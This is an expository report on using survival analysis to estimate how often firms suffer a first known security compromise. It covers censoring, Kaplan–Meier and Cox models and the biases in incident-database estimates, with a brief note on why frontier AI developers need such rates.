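# Survival analysis of the time to a firm's first known compromise

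## What is measured, and why firms never known to be breached count

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. Its best-known use is in medicine, where the event is often a death or a relapse, but *High-Dimensional Survival Analysis* (Salerno and Li, 2022) also lists bankruptcy and a missed mortgage payment among the events studied this way. In computer security the event is a break-in, and the practical question is how likely an intruder is to compromise a given firm in the next year.

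The yearly chance of a first compromise is hard to estimate because many firms have no recorded date of compromise. In *Survival of the safest*, Whitman, Kriletic and colleagues checked large American companies against a public database of security incidents. Their preliminary analysis had 31 incidents across 500 companies between 2004 and 2019, so at least 469 companies had no known incident. Any estimate of the yearly chance depends heavily on how the analyst treats these companies.

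### The terms, on a small example

In an invented example, an analyst lists 200 firms on 1 January 2024 and follows them until 31 December 2025, whether or not they suffer a breach. Such a list, fixed in advance and followed over a stated period, is called a cohort.

The event is a firm's first known compromise, meaning the earliest intrusion that someone has detected and that has become known to whoever compiles the data. If a firm discloses the theft of a customer database in May 2024 and another theft a year later, only the first counts, so the event falls in May 2024. The definition is limited to known compromises because an analyst can check whether a compromise is on record, but it is much harder to establish whether an unrecorded one took place. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) similarly advise cancer researchers to choose an end-point that nobody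 can misclassify, which is why they regard death from any cause as more robust than death from one particular cause.

Suppose 20 of the 200 firms have their first known compromise during 2024. At the end of that year, the data provider stops covering 90 of the other 180, for reasons unrelated to their security. Of the 90 firms still covered, 9 have their first known compromise during 2025, and 81 reach the end of the study without one.

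A firm-year is one year of observing a firm that has not yet had a known compromise. A firm that reaches the end of 2025 without one contributes two firm-years, and a firm whose compromise becomes known at the end of June 2024 contributes half of one. Epidemiologists count in the same way. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide, describes cohort studies as based on the "person-time" of follow-up. If the compromises fall in the middle of the year on average, the 200 firms contribute 275.5 firm-years in total.

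The pooled rate is the number of first known compromises divided by the total firm-years, with all firms treated alike. Here it is 29 divided by 275.5, or about 10.5 per 100 firm-years.

The hazard is the rate at which a first known compromise occurs at a given moment among firms that have not yet had one. *survivalGPU* (2026), which presents software for fitting survival models, gives the same definition for individuals "still at risk". In the example, the hazard stayed level at one in ten, with 20 events among 200 firms in 2024 and 9 among 90 in 2025. The number of events fell because there were fewer firms left to observe.

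A firm is right-censored if its observation ends before any known compromise, so the data give only a lower limit on its waiting time. The 90 firms that left the data at the end of 2024 went more than one year without a known compromise, and the 81 that reached the end of 2025 went more than two. In total, 171 of the 200 firms are right-censored, a smaller share than in the cohort of Whitman and colleagues.

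### Two opposite mistakes

Right-censored firms have no known breach, so there is no breach date to enter for them. Analysts may be tempted, as a shortcut, to drop these firms or record them as safe.

Dropping all the firms never known to be breached leaves 29 firms, every one of them compromised, with an average wait of under ten months. That would suggest nearly any firm can expect a breach within the year. Analysts who start from a database of breaches, with no list of the firms that stayed off it, make this mistake, probably without meaning to. A milder form of the mistake drops only the firms whose observation was too short. To estimate the chance of a known compromise within two years, an analyst might keep the 110 firms whose two-year outcome is certain and discard the 90 that left early. This also overstates the risk. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical prediction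 models, explains that patients with short follow-up are counted if they die but dropped if they survive. Similarly, the firms that left the data at the end of 2024 are discarded, while firms from the same group with a known compromise that year are kept.

Recording the firms as safe pushes the estimate the other way. The 90 firms that left early are counted as having had no compromise in 2025, although nobody was watching them. If their hazard was the same as everyone else's, about 9 of them were compromised that year but are recorded as safe.

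The table gives the result of each treatment on the same 200 firms and the same 29 events.

| Treatment of firms with no known compromise | Firm-years counted | Events per 100 firm-years | Estimated chance within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop all of them | 23.5 | 123 | 100% |
| Drop only those that left early | 185.5 | 15.6 | 26% |
| Record all of them as safe for both years | 365.5 | 7.9 | 14.5% |
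| Treat them as right-censored | 275.5 | 10.5 | 19% |

To account for censoring, the analyst calculates the chance of avoiding a known compromise separately for each year. Of the 200 firms under observation in 2024, 180 (90%) had no known compromise that year. Of the 90 under observation in 2025, 81 (also 90%) had none. The chance of avoiding a known compromise in both years is therefore 0.9 times 0.9, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of having one. The 90 firms that left early count in full for 2024, when the analyst could observe them, and not at all for 2025. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate such chances from incomplete data. Clark and colleagues explain that each subject contributes information for as long as it is known to be event-free.

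The same two shortcuts are common in medical data. In *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014) set out to estimate the five-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from the records of a large health system in the American Midwest. For 71% of the patients, the records did not run long enough to show whether either event happened within five years. They note that earlier work had either discarded such patients or counted them as having had neither event, and that both practices bias the estimated risk.

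The size of the bias depends on how much of the data is incomplete. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 individuals whose true waiting times they knew, under a design that cuts off observation of about 31% of them before the event. The true median wait was 25.0 time units. The Kaplan–Meier method gave 25.1, and deleting the censored individuals gave 22.1. That error might be tolerable, but at least 94% of the companies in Whitman and colleagues' cohort had no known incident. Deleting them would leave at most 6% of the cohort, all of them companies with a known incident.

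A related error can occur at the start of observation. Salerno and Li warn that the analyst has to choose carefully when the clock starts. If it starts when a firm is founded, but the firm enters the data only when it appears on a list of large companies ten years later, nobody could have recorded a compromise during those ten years. Statisticians call this left truncation. Counting those years as firm-years without a compromise makes the hazard look lower than it is. In a simulation, Alligon and colleagues found that ignoring late entry made survival estimates too high. This report's definition of a firm-year excludes such years.

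Censoring requires firms that leave observation to face the same later risk of compromise as those that stay. A fixed closing date meets this condition, as *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* points out, because the date is unrelated to any firm's prospects. Other exits may not meet it. If firms with weak security tend to fail or sell themselves cheaply, the remaining firms are the more secure ones, and the estimated risk is too low.

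A firm that ceases to exist when it is acquired cannot be compromised later, but treating it as censored assumes that it still could be. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which this assumption raised the estimated five-year chance of relapse from 0.316 to 0.515, because patients who had died counted as still able to relapse. The effect should be much smaller for a one-year forecast about a firm that exists today, since few firms cease to exist within a year.

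### When the intruder got in, when the firm found out, when the public learned

A compromise has at least three dates, and people often use "the date of the breach" for any of them. The entry date is when the intruder got in, the discovery date is when the firm found out, and the disclosure date is when the public learned of it.

The dates can lie far apart, as they did at F5, an American company whose networking and security products are used by most large corporations. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) cites unnamed people briefed by the company who put the break-in in late 2023. F5 declined to comment on that account, so the entry date is the least certain of the three dates. The company discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After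 Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). F5 stated in its regulatory filing that the US Department of Justice had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted, so part of the 67 days between discovery and disclosure had official approval.

Suppose F5 had no earlier compromise on record and belongs to a cohort that closes on 31 December 2024. The analyst enters it as right-censored, with no known compromise, although state-backed hackers have been inside its systems for about a year. If the cohort closes a year later, F5 has an event dated October 2025. Both entries are correct under the method, because the event is a *known* compromise and the public did not know of this one until October 2025.

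Delays of this kind are common, although most are shorter. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 breach notices that organisations had filed with the Attorney General of California between 2012 and 2020. The median time from breach to identification was 20 days, from identification to notification 44 days, and from breach to notification 102 days. The medians do not add up, partly because each comes from a different subset of notices. A quarter of the notices with a known breach date came more than 223 days after the breach. Dominion National had the longest delay, at 3,222 days. Its breach began as early as 2010, and its notice came in June 2019.

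The law obliges organisations to report breaches of Californians' personal data, so these notices are a weaker guide to the theft of source code or trade secrets. Intruders who want to stay hidden also go undetected for longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. It reports a median time from intrusion to detection of 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. Both figures leave out intrusions not yet found, so the true times are presumably longer.

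It would be better to run the clock to the entry date, when the defence failed, but the analyst usually doesn't have that date. In the California data, 37% of the notices lacked either the breach date or the identification date. In some cases the firm will never know when the intruder entered. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed in place for nearly 400 days in networks where logs are commonly deleted after 90, so the evidence of how the intruder entered is gone before anyone looks. The analyst must then use the disclosure date. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), which tested whether audit reports under an American financial-reporting law help to predict breaches, built its hazard model on the dates of breach reports. Its data ended at the close of 2016, so an intrusion that happened in November 2016 but came to light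 in February 2017 would not be included.

If every disclosure came exactly 102 days after entry, the yearly rate over a long period would hardly change, because each event would simply move about three months later. The distortion is larger when observation is short or the delay itself changes. In the California notices, the median time from breach to notification rose from 54.5 days in 2012 to 146 days in 2020, so the most recent months of a cohort can look safer than they were. If a compromise never becomes known, the delay never ends, and censoring does not correct for this.

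### One rate for all firms, or a rate for each

Such a rate is especially useful to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, because the security they need depends on how often they should expect a serious intrusion. Their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are worth stealing. But these firms are few and mostly young, so their own history provides little data, and any estimate has to draw on data from other firms.

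The simpler way to borrow is to apply the pooled rate of a larger population to every firm in it. In the invented cohort above, each firm would get the same 10.5 compromises per 100 firm-years, whether it was a bank with 50,000 employees or a regional gas supplier. The other way is to let the hazard depend on recorded properties of the firm, which statisticians call covariates. Researchers who study corporate failure routinely do this. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) treats it as reasonable to assume that a firm's survival time depends on factors such as its revenue, its liquidity and its competitiveness within its sector, and therefore includes them in the model.

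Some early evidence suggests that the risk of compromise also varies with the kind of firm. Whitman and colleagues found more incidents at financial and healthcare companies than at energy and communications companies, and a higher risk at more profitable ones. The data include only 31 events across the industries, so those differences could easily shift as more data come in. A pooled rate uses every event to estimate a single number, but it will be wrong for any firm that differs much from the average. A rate that depends on the firm's properties can correct for that, but it is less precise because it has to estimate several numbers from the same few events. For an AI developer, it must also extrapolate to a kind of firm that hardly appears in the data. The choice between the two rates depends on whether the correction is worth the loss of precision.

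## How hazard models turn waiting times into yearly rates

The pooled rate and the firm-specific rate come from the same equations and differ only in how many quantities the analyst estimates. As an example small enough to work through by hand, suppose ten firms are observed from the same day for up to five years. One has its first known compromise at the end of year 2, another has its first at the end of year 4, and the other eight reach the end of year 5 without one.

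### Survival, hazard and likelihood

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a firm goes more than t years without a known compromise. It starts at 1 and never rises. For a firm that has gone t years without a known compromise, the hazard, h(t), is the probability of one in the next short interval, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks towards zero. It is a rate per year, not a probability, so it can exceed 1, as Jenkins points out in the lecture notes *Survival Analysis* (2005).

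Each function determines the other:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral, called the cumulative hazard, adds up all the hazard a firm has faced by time t. The exponential appears because a firm has to get through every short interval in turn. It gets through an interval of length d at time u with probability about 1 − h(u)d, which for small d is almost equal to exp(−h(u)d). Multiplying these terms adds their exponents. If the hazard is a constant h, the formula becomes S(t) = exp(−ht). *Attributing Hacks* (Liu, Smola and colleagues, 2016), which fits a hazard model to hacked websites, notes that radioactive decay follows the same equation.

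The formula also turns a yearly rate h into a yearly probability, 1 − exp(−h). At a hazard of 0.04 a year the probability is 3.9%, close to the rate itself, but at a hazard of 1 a year it is 63%.

The analyst estimates the hazard by choosing the value that maximizes the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed records are under a given hazard. A firm with a first known compromise at time t went t years without one and then had the event, so it contributes h(t)S(t). A firm right-censored at time t contributes S(t), the probability of a wait longer than t. The likelihood for the whole cohort is the product of these contributions.

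Rodríguez observes in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function* that both kinds of contribution contain S(t), since both kinds of firm went t years without a compromise. The event only adds the factor h(t). The eight firms without a compromise therefore have a large effect on the estimate. Each multiplies the likelihood by S(5), which is higher when the hazard is lower, so each lowers the estimated hazard.

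If investigators can establish only that the intruder got in between times a and b, the firm still fits the same scheme and contributes S(a) − S(b) to the likelihood. Liu and colleagues needed this because they learned of a hack only when the website later appeared on a blacklist, a third party's list of compromised sites. Sites not blacklisted by the end of the study contributed S(t), as censored firms do.

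### The pooled rate as a survival model

Suppose the hazard is the same constant h for all ten firms throughout. The firm with a compromise at year 2 contributes h·exp(−2h), and the one with a compromise at year 4 contributes h·exp(−4h). Each of the other eight contributes exp(−5h). Multiplied together, they give

L(h) = h² exp(−46h)

where 46 is the total number of firm-years: 2 + 4 + 8 × 5. The logarithm of this is 2 log h − 46h, and its slope is 2/h − 46. The slope is zero, and the likelihood at its highest, when h = 2/46, or 0.043 a year.

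In a hazard model with a constant hazard h and no covariates, the maximum-likelihood estimate of h is the pooled rate, which is the number of events divided by the number of firm-years. Rodríguez proves this for any number of events and any total observation time. He also shows that treating the number of events as a Poisson count (the standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of h times the firm-years gives the same likelihood, up to a constant.

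An analyst who divides the number of first compromises by firm-years has fitted a simple survival model. Rodríguez notes that this estimator is optimal only if the risk is constant. The analyst can relax that assumption by letting the hazard change over time, differ between firms, or both, but each addition means more quantities to estimate.

The estimated rate is imprecise when there are few events. *Basic Quantities and Models* (Rocke, 2024) gives its variance as approximately the squared rate divided by the number of events. With two events and an estimated rate of 0.043, the standard error is 0.031. Adding a hundred firms without a compromise would greatly lower the estimate, but the standard error would still be about 70% of it.

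If the analyst drops the eight censored firms, the remaining two have 6 firm-years between them, and the rate becomes 2/6, or 0.33 a year, which is nearly eight times too high. At that rate, the chance that eight firms would all go five years without a compromise is less than two in a million.

A sample that contains only breached firms is what Jenkins calls right-truncated. Jenkins corrects the likelihood by conditioning each contribution on the event having happened in time for the subject to enter the sample. For the two breached firms and a five-year window, this means dividing each contribution by 1 − S(5). The corrected likelihood is highest as the hazard approaches zero, because compromises at years 2 and 4 are no more concentrated early in the window than evenly spread events would be. The correction therefore removes the bias but leaves almost no information about the level of the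 rate.

*Stratified Regression Analysis of Zero-Truncated Recurrent Event Data* (2025) addresses a similar problem for events that can recur. It aims to draw conclusions about a general population from the subjects with at least one event, possibly with some additional information. For firms, the most useful addition would be a count of those with no event, which a cohort supplies.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate, step by step

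With a constant hazard of 2/46 a year, the chance of a known compromise within five years is 1 − exp(−5 × 2/46), or 19.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method gives almost the same figure without assuming a constant hazard. It multiplies together the shares of firms that get through each year without a known compromise, as in the cohort of 200 firms.

| End of year | Firms at risk | First known compromises | Share getting through | Estimated S(t) |
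| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10/10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9/9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8/8 | 0.80 |

The five-year risk is therefore 20%. In this cohort, the simple proportion of firms that had a compromise, two in ten, gives the same figure because every other firm stayed for the full five years. The method is more useful when some firms leave early, as 90 of the 200 did.

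Kaplan–Meier estimates are less suited to giving a yearly rate. The estimated curve is a series of steps, so it has no well-defined slope from which to calculate a hazard (Jenkins). Taken literally, the curve for the ten firms has a hazard of zero in years 1, 3 and 5, which is not a sound basis for planning. The curve also ends with the data, and extending it to year 6 requires another assumption. If the analyst assumes a constant hazard over the five years in which survival fell to 0.80, that hazard is 0.045 a year, close to the pooled 0.043.

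A related method, the Nelson–Aalen estimator, calculates the share of at-risk firms that have the event each time one occurs, then adds up these shares. Its estimate of the cumulative hazard after five years is 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.21, an average of 0.042 a year. Jenkins reports that the difference between the two methods is often negligible in samples of the size common in the social sciences.

### The Cox model

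To let the rate differ between firms, most analysts multiply a common hazard by a factor that depends on covariates:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard of a reference firm, and x is a covariate such as size. If x is 1 for large firms and 0 for small ones, exp(β) is the hazard ratio of large firms to small ones. The model is called a "proportional hazards" model because this ratio is the same at every t.

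The simplest version of the model keeps the baseline hazard constant over time. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki show that the likelihood then still has the Poisson form, so an analyst can fit the model with ordinary software for count data. If the only covariate is whether a firm is large or small, the estimated rate for each group is its number of compromises divided by its firm-years. Suppose that four of the ten firms are large and six are small, and that the compromise at year 2 hit a large firm and the one at year 4 a small firm. The large firms then have one compromise in 17 firm-years, or 0.059 a year, and the small firms have one in 29, or 0.034 a year. The hazard ratio of large to small firms is 1.71.

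In 1972, the statistician David Cox showed how to estimate the hazard ratio, r, without any assumption about the baseline hazard. His method, the partial likelihood, uses only the moments at which events occur. Given that one of the firms at risk is compromised at each such moment, the method calculates the probability that it would be the firm that actually was. At year 2, four large firms, each with weight r, and six small firms, each with weight 1, are at risk, so the probability that a particular large firm has the event is r/(4r + 6). At year 4, three large and six small firms remain, and the probability for a particular small firm is 1/(3r + 6). The baseline hazard cancels from both fractions because it multiplies every firm's hazard equally at any one moment. The product of the two fractions is highest when r is √3, or about 1.73.

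This is close to the 1.71 from the constant-hazard model, but two events are too few to draw conclusions from either figure. The two models' estimates would differ more if the hazard changed sharply during the study and the mix of firms changed with it.

Because the baseline cancels, the hazard ratio does not depend on the time scale. *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) explains that the partial likelihood depends on the order of events, and Jenkins invites his students to double all the survival times in an example and confirm that the coefficients do not change. If the ten firms had been observed for five weeks, with compromises at the end of weeks 2 and 4, the hazard ratio would still be 1.73, but the yearly hazard would be about 52 times as high. A firm therefore needs more than a hazard ratio to estimate how often to expect a compromise.

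To get an absolute rate, the analyst must also estimate the baseline hazard. *Spectral Survival Analysis* mentions modified versions of the Nelson–Aalen and Kaplan–Meier methods for this. In the modified Nelson–Aalen estimator, each event adds to the cumulative hazard one divided by the total weight of the firms at risk, rather than one divided by their number. At year 2 the total weight is 4 × 1.73 + 6, so the event adds 0.077. At year 4 it is 3 × 1.73 + 6, so the event adds 0.089. A small firm's cumulative hazard over the five years is therefore 0.167, or 0.033 a year. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 0.058 a year for a large firm. The five-year risk is 15% for a small firm and 25% for a large one.

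Published studies often report only the hazard ratios, so an analyst who wants a yearly rate has to take a base rate from elsewhere. The ratio in the example applies to the rate for a small reference firm. A pooled rate already includes large firms, so multiplying it by the ratio overstates the rate for a large firm. Here, 0.043 times 1.73 gives 0.074 a year, about 30% above the model's own estimate. An analyst therefore has to work out which mix of firms an outside rate describes before combining it with a ratio.

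A hazard model can also add the effects of features instead of multiplying them. In Liu and colleagues' model, each feature of a website, such as a piece of code that reveals the software version, adds its own amount to the hazard, and that amount can jump at certain dates. They allow jumps because a software flaw endangers a site only once an attacker has found a way to exploit it, and the danger can then rise suddenly. A Cox model with a fixed coefficient for each feature would average the quiet and the dangerous periods.

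### Yearly records and covariates that change

Most covariates of firms are updated once a year, with the annual accounts, and sometimes only the year of a compromise is certain. A discrete-time model suits such data better. The analyst makes one row for each firm in each year, through the year of its first known compromise or its last year of observation, and marks the row 1 if the compromise happened that year and 0 if it didn't. The ten firms yield 46 rows, two of which are marked 1.

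In this setting the hazard is a probability: the chance that a firm with no known compromise before a given year has one during it. The complementary log-log model relates it to covariates as follows:

h = 1 − exp(−exp(αⱼ + βx))

where αⱼ sets the baseline for year j. The odd shape follows from the continuous-time model. A firm gets through a year with a probability of exp(−H), where H is its cumulative hazard over that year, and under proportional hazards a covariate multiplies H by exp(βx). Writing the baseline's H as exp(αⱼ) gives the formula. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a software manual, cites a proof by Prentice and Gloeckler from 1978 that β is identical to the coefficient of the continuous-time model. So exp(β) is still a hazard ratio, even though the analyst knows only the year of each event.

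Many analysts use logistic regression on the same rows. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, suspects this is mainly because they know it better. Its coefficients describe odds rather than hazards, but the difference is small when yearly risks are low. If the baseline risk is 4% a year, doubling the hazard raises it to 7.8%, and doubling the odds raises it to 7.7%.

With no covariates and a single α for all years, the estimated yearly probability is 2/46. With a separate α for each year, the estimates are 0, 1/10, 0, 1/9 and 0, and multiplying together each year's probability of no compromise gives the Kaplan–Meier result. The analyst can also choose a baseline between these two extremes, such as one that rises or falls steadily. All of these models give an absolute probability for each firm and year within the data, with no separate step to estimate the baseline.

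*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* applied a model of this form to Dutch bankruptcies from 2009 to 2024. Each observation is an economic sector on a court hearing day, and the event is the start of a burst of bankruptcies, so the results are not yearly rates for firms. Sector explained most of the variation in the data, and year explained less.

Separate yearly rows also let a covariate, such as security spending, take a different value each year. With one row per firm, the analyst must pick a single value. Jenkins notes that the value at the start ignores all later values, and that the value just before the event does not exist for censored cases.

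Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2019), in *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, used a changing covariate to study the time to a first patent application among companies that supply CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The firms received their first CERN orders at different times between 1995 and 2008, so each counted as "not yet a supplier" before its first order and as a supplier afterwards. Supplying CERN was associated with a higher hazard of a first patent application, but only after a lag of five to eight years. Coding the firms as suppliers from the start would have counted the years before their first orders as years of supplying CERN.

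The same design could test whether a rise in security spending lowers the hazard of a first known compromise, and how long the effect takes. But a firm that finds an intruder in March may spend heavily on the response before the year ends. If the row for that year contains the full year's spending, the model will associate high spending with compromise. Using the previous year's figure avoids this.

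Yearly rows lose some information. Rodríguez explains that if a subject leaves partway through an interval, the analyst must censor it at the end of the previous one, because nobody knows whether the event would have happened in the rest of the interval. A firm that leaves in the middle of year 5 therefore counts for four years in the yearly rows and four and a half in the constant-hazard model.

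### Which clock to use

In each of these models, the analyst must define t, which can be the time since the firm's founding, the time since its stock-market listing, or the calendar year. Under a constant hazard, the choice makes no difference because every firm-year counts equally. In a Cox model, the choice determines which firms the partial likelihood compares, a point that *Analysis of follow-up data in large biobank cohorts* makes about medical studies.

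A firm founded in 1990 and listed in 2010 might have its first known compromise in 2021. If the hazard model measures time by firm age, it compares this firm with others at age 31, in whatever year they reached it. If it measures time since listing, it compares the firm with others eleven years after their own listings. If it uses calendar time, it compares the firm with all others under observation in 2021 that had no known compromise yet.

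Epidemiologists have argued for years about whether to use a patient's age or the time since joining the study as the time scale. *A reference relative time-scale as an alternative to chronological age* reports that some comparisons found the choice hardly affected the estimated effects, while others found substantial differences. It advises particular care with exposures that closely follow calendar time.

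The calendar year seems a better default clock for firms than age, because security budgets, attack tools and disclosure laws all change from year to year. With firm age as the clock, the model may compare a firm in 2021 with a firm of the same age in 2008. If both security spending and attacks rose in between, higher spending will appear to go with a higher hazard. The calendar clock avoids this because it compares firms only within the same period. The case for using age is stronger in medicine, where the risk of death rises steeply with it, but no equally strong reason ties a firm's risk to its age. Age can instead be a covariate if the data can support one.

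The drawback of a calendar-time baseline is that it can be estimated only up to the end of the data. To forecast next year's rate, the analyst has to make an assumption, perhaps that next year's baseline will resemble the average of the last few years. This is a judgement about what attackers will do, and the analyst can't check it in advance against the cohort.

### Firms that enter observation late

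Left truncation is common in data on firms, because most firms are older than the data. Suppose time is measured by firm age and all ten firms were ten years old when observation began. Counting the years before observation would give 146 firm-years and a yearly rate of 0.014, about a third of the correct rate. Alligon and colleagues call this error immortality bias.

To correct this, the analyst divides each firm's contribution to the likelihood by S(10), the probability of reaching age ten without a known compromise, because only firms that did so belong in the cohort. A censored firm then contributes S(15)/S(10). With a constant hazard, this is exp(−15h)/exp(−10h), or exp(−5h), which covers only the five years under observation. The estimate returns to 2/46. In the Kaplan–Meier and Cox methods, the analyst adds each firm to the group at risk only from its age at entry. In the discrete-time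 model, the analyst only has to delete the rows for the years before entry, which Jenkins describes as a "convenient cancelling" of terms.

Adding the delay as a covariate is not a substitute for the proper correction. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* makes this point about cancer survivors who joined a study a median of eight years after diagnosis, by which time many of the most seriously ill had died. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* finds that the correction gives unbiased hazard ratios if the delay is known. The correction also requires that, among subjects with the same covariates, the time of entry is unrelated to the time of the event. A data provider that starts to cover a firm because of rumours about a breach would violate this condition.

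A firm that was compromised before the data begin usually goes on trading and may be in the cohort, whereas a patient who died before a study began cannot enrol in it. Unless the analyst checks the firm's history and removes the firm, its second known compromise enters the data as its first.

### Closure, acquisition and the years after a first compromise

Some firms disappear during observation. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* left out financial variables partly because many firms close without going bankrupt, such as by merging or restructuring. In a study of compromises, bankruptcy and these other exits all end a firm's record without a known compromise.

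Salerno and Li call an event a competing risk if it rules out the event under study. They call two events semi-competing if only one of them rules out the other, as death rules out the progression of a disease. Acquisition and compromise are semi-competing, since a compromised firm can still be acquired.

How to handle such exits depends on what the analyst wants to estimate, which may be the hazard of a compromise while the firm exists. Jenkins shows that if the risks of compromise and takeover are independent, their hazards sum to the total hazard and the likelihood splits into a separate factor for each. The analyst can then estimate the hazard of compromise by treating acquired firms as censored on the day of the takeover.

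The other quantity is the probability that a compromise becomes known before the firm disappears, which depends on both hazards. Suppose the firms in the example also face a constant acquisition hazard of 0.05 a year. The five-year probability of a known compromise falls from 19.5% to 17.4%, because some firms are acquired before they have a known compromise. The one-year probability falls only from 4.3% to 4.2%. For a yearly rate, the assumption of independence is a bigger concern than this adjustment. Nobody can confirm it from the data, because nobody can observe when an acquired firm would have had its first compromise.

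A first known compromise also ends a firm's record in these models, although the firm is still at risk. Liu and colleagues justify this for websites by assuming that an attacker who takes over a site keeps others out, or that the site stays on the blacklist as long as it is infected. Neither assumption fits a large firm, which can have several intruders at once and can be compromised again after removing them.

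In the ten-firm cohort, the hazard calculation leaves out the years after the two breached firms' first compromises, which total four. If neither firm had another compromise in that time, the rate of all known compromises would be 2/50, or 0.04 a year. One more would make it 3/50, or 0.06. The hazard of 0.043 applies only to firms with no known compromise so far, so the model gives no rate for the two breached firms. Their risk might be higher than before if other intruders now see them as easy targets, or lower if they have rebuilt their defences. Removing breached firms from the group can also change the estimate for those that remain. If the weakest firms tend to have their first compromise early, the average hazard among the rest will fall over time, even if no single firm has become more secure.

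## Average rates and firm-level predictions from incident databases

An analyst without a cohort can try to estimate a yearly rate from a database of publicly reported incidents. Such databases hold tens of thousands of events, compared with 31 in the cohort of Whitman and colleagues. But they omit firms with no incident, so the analyst has to decide how many of those firms to count.

### A typical firm's yearly risk

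The main estimate of this kind comes from the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The study uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, which the data company Zywave compiles from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Over the study period, 2008 to 2024, the estimated chance that a typical organization would have at least one incident in the next twelve months rose from 2.5% to 9.3%.

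The analysts cut the period into overlapping 12-month windows, counted each organization's incidents in each window, and fitted a random-effects model. In such a model, each organization has its own underlying incident rate, and the analyst estimates the average and spread of those rates instead of each one separately.

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) contains the fitted values of an earlier version of the model, for 2012 to 2021. In that version, organizations' yearly incident rates follow a log-normal distribution, so a few organizations can have far higher rates than the rest. The number of incidents an organization has in a year follows a Poisson distribution with that organization's rate as its mean. The fitted values imply an average of 0.149 incidents per organization per year. The chance of at least one incident in a year is lower, about 12.9%, because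 some organizations have several in the same year.

The overlapping windows produced as many as 107 observations per organization, which the institute treated as a larger sample that justified more confidence. But a single incident can fall into as many as twelve windows, and the underlying record covers only ten years, so the overlap smooths the trend without adding evidence. Incidents also cluster. A 2020 ransomware attack on the software company Blackbaud produced incidents at more than 800 other organizations, so 800 entries in the database may reflect a single intrusion.

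The event is also much broader than a first known compromise. It includes repeat incidents, accidental disclosures, lost or stolen equipment, misuse by employees and attacks that only make a website unavailable. In the 2022 edition, system intrusions and ransomware together made up 56% of events. The yearly chance of a known intrusion must therefore be well below the headline figure, even without considering which firms that figure describes.

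### Which firms count

The Cyentia Institute calls the 9.3% an upper-bound estimate. Its denominator includes only organizations in the incident database, all of which have had a recorded incident at some time. Leaving out firms with no recorded incident made the rate nearly eight times too high in the earlier ten-firm example.

With this denominator, the length of the record also sets a minimum for the estimate. If every firm in a database existed for the full ten years and had at least one incident in that time, the average yearly chance comes out at 10% or more, whatever the true risk in the wider population. In the 2022 edition, 78% of the organizations had exactly one incident in ten years, and the estimate was 12.9%. Most of that figure comes from including only organizations that had an incident. For a 17-year record the minimum average would be 5.9%, and the series in the 2025 edition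 rises from below that level to above it. The rise depends less on the denominator because it reflects a growing number of incidents per year, although the institute attributes part of the early growth to new disclosure laws.

The institute made this choice partly because nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, and some of them may hardly use computers or may have no duty to disclose a breach. It also argues that organizations prone to future incidents have "probably had one at some point in the past", and that a high estimate is safer for managing risk. Leaving out such organizations is reasonable, since a rate that includes millions of tiny firms with nothing to steal would be of little use to a large company. The claim about past incidents is harder to accept. The institute's own 2020 edition, discussed below, found that nearly 40% of the largest American companies, which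 obviously use computers, had no known incident in a decade. A young firm may also be just as exposed as an old one but have had less time to be breached.

A censored-data analysis would separate the two issues. The analyst would first decide which firms are exposed, using criteria that do not depend on whether a firm is compromised, such as a minimum revenue or a duty to disclose. The cohort would be all firms that met the criteria at the start, including those that avoided compromise through security or luck.

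In the 2022 edition, the Cyentia Institute still published a lower bound alongside the upper one, so comparing the two shows how much the denominator matters. The lower bound divides by all registered firms in the United States. The table gives the estimated yearly chance of at least one incident under each bound.

| Annual revenue | Only firms with a recorded incident | All registered US firms | Ratio |
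| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than $100 billion | 29.33% | 29.30% | 1.0 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 21.93% | 14.20% | 1.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 17.04% | 6.56% | 2.6 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 12.95% | 2.18% | 5.9 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.53% | 0.46% | 25 |

The choice of bound makes no difference for the very largest firms, presumably because nearly all of them are already in the database. For a firm with revenue of $50 million, the two bounds are about one incident every nine years and one every two centuries. In 2022 the institute said that the true rate lies between the bounds and advised readers to choose according to their tolerance for risk, but in 2025 it dropped the lower bound.

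### Two comparisons of large and small firms

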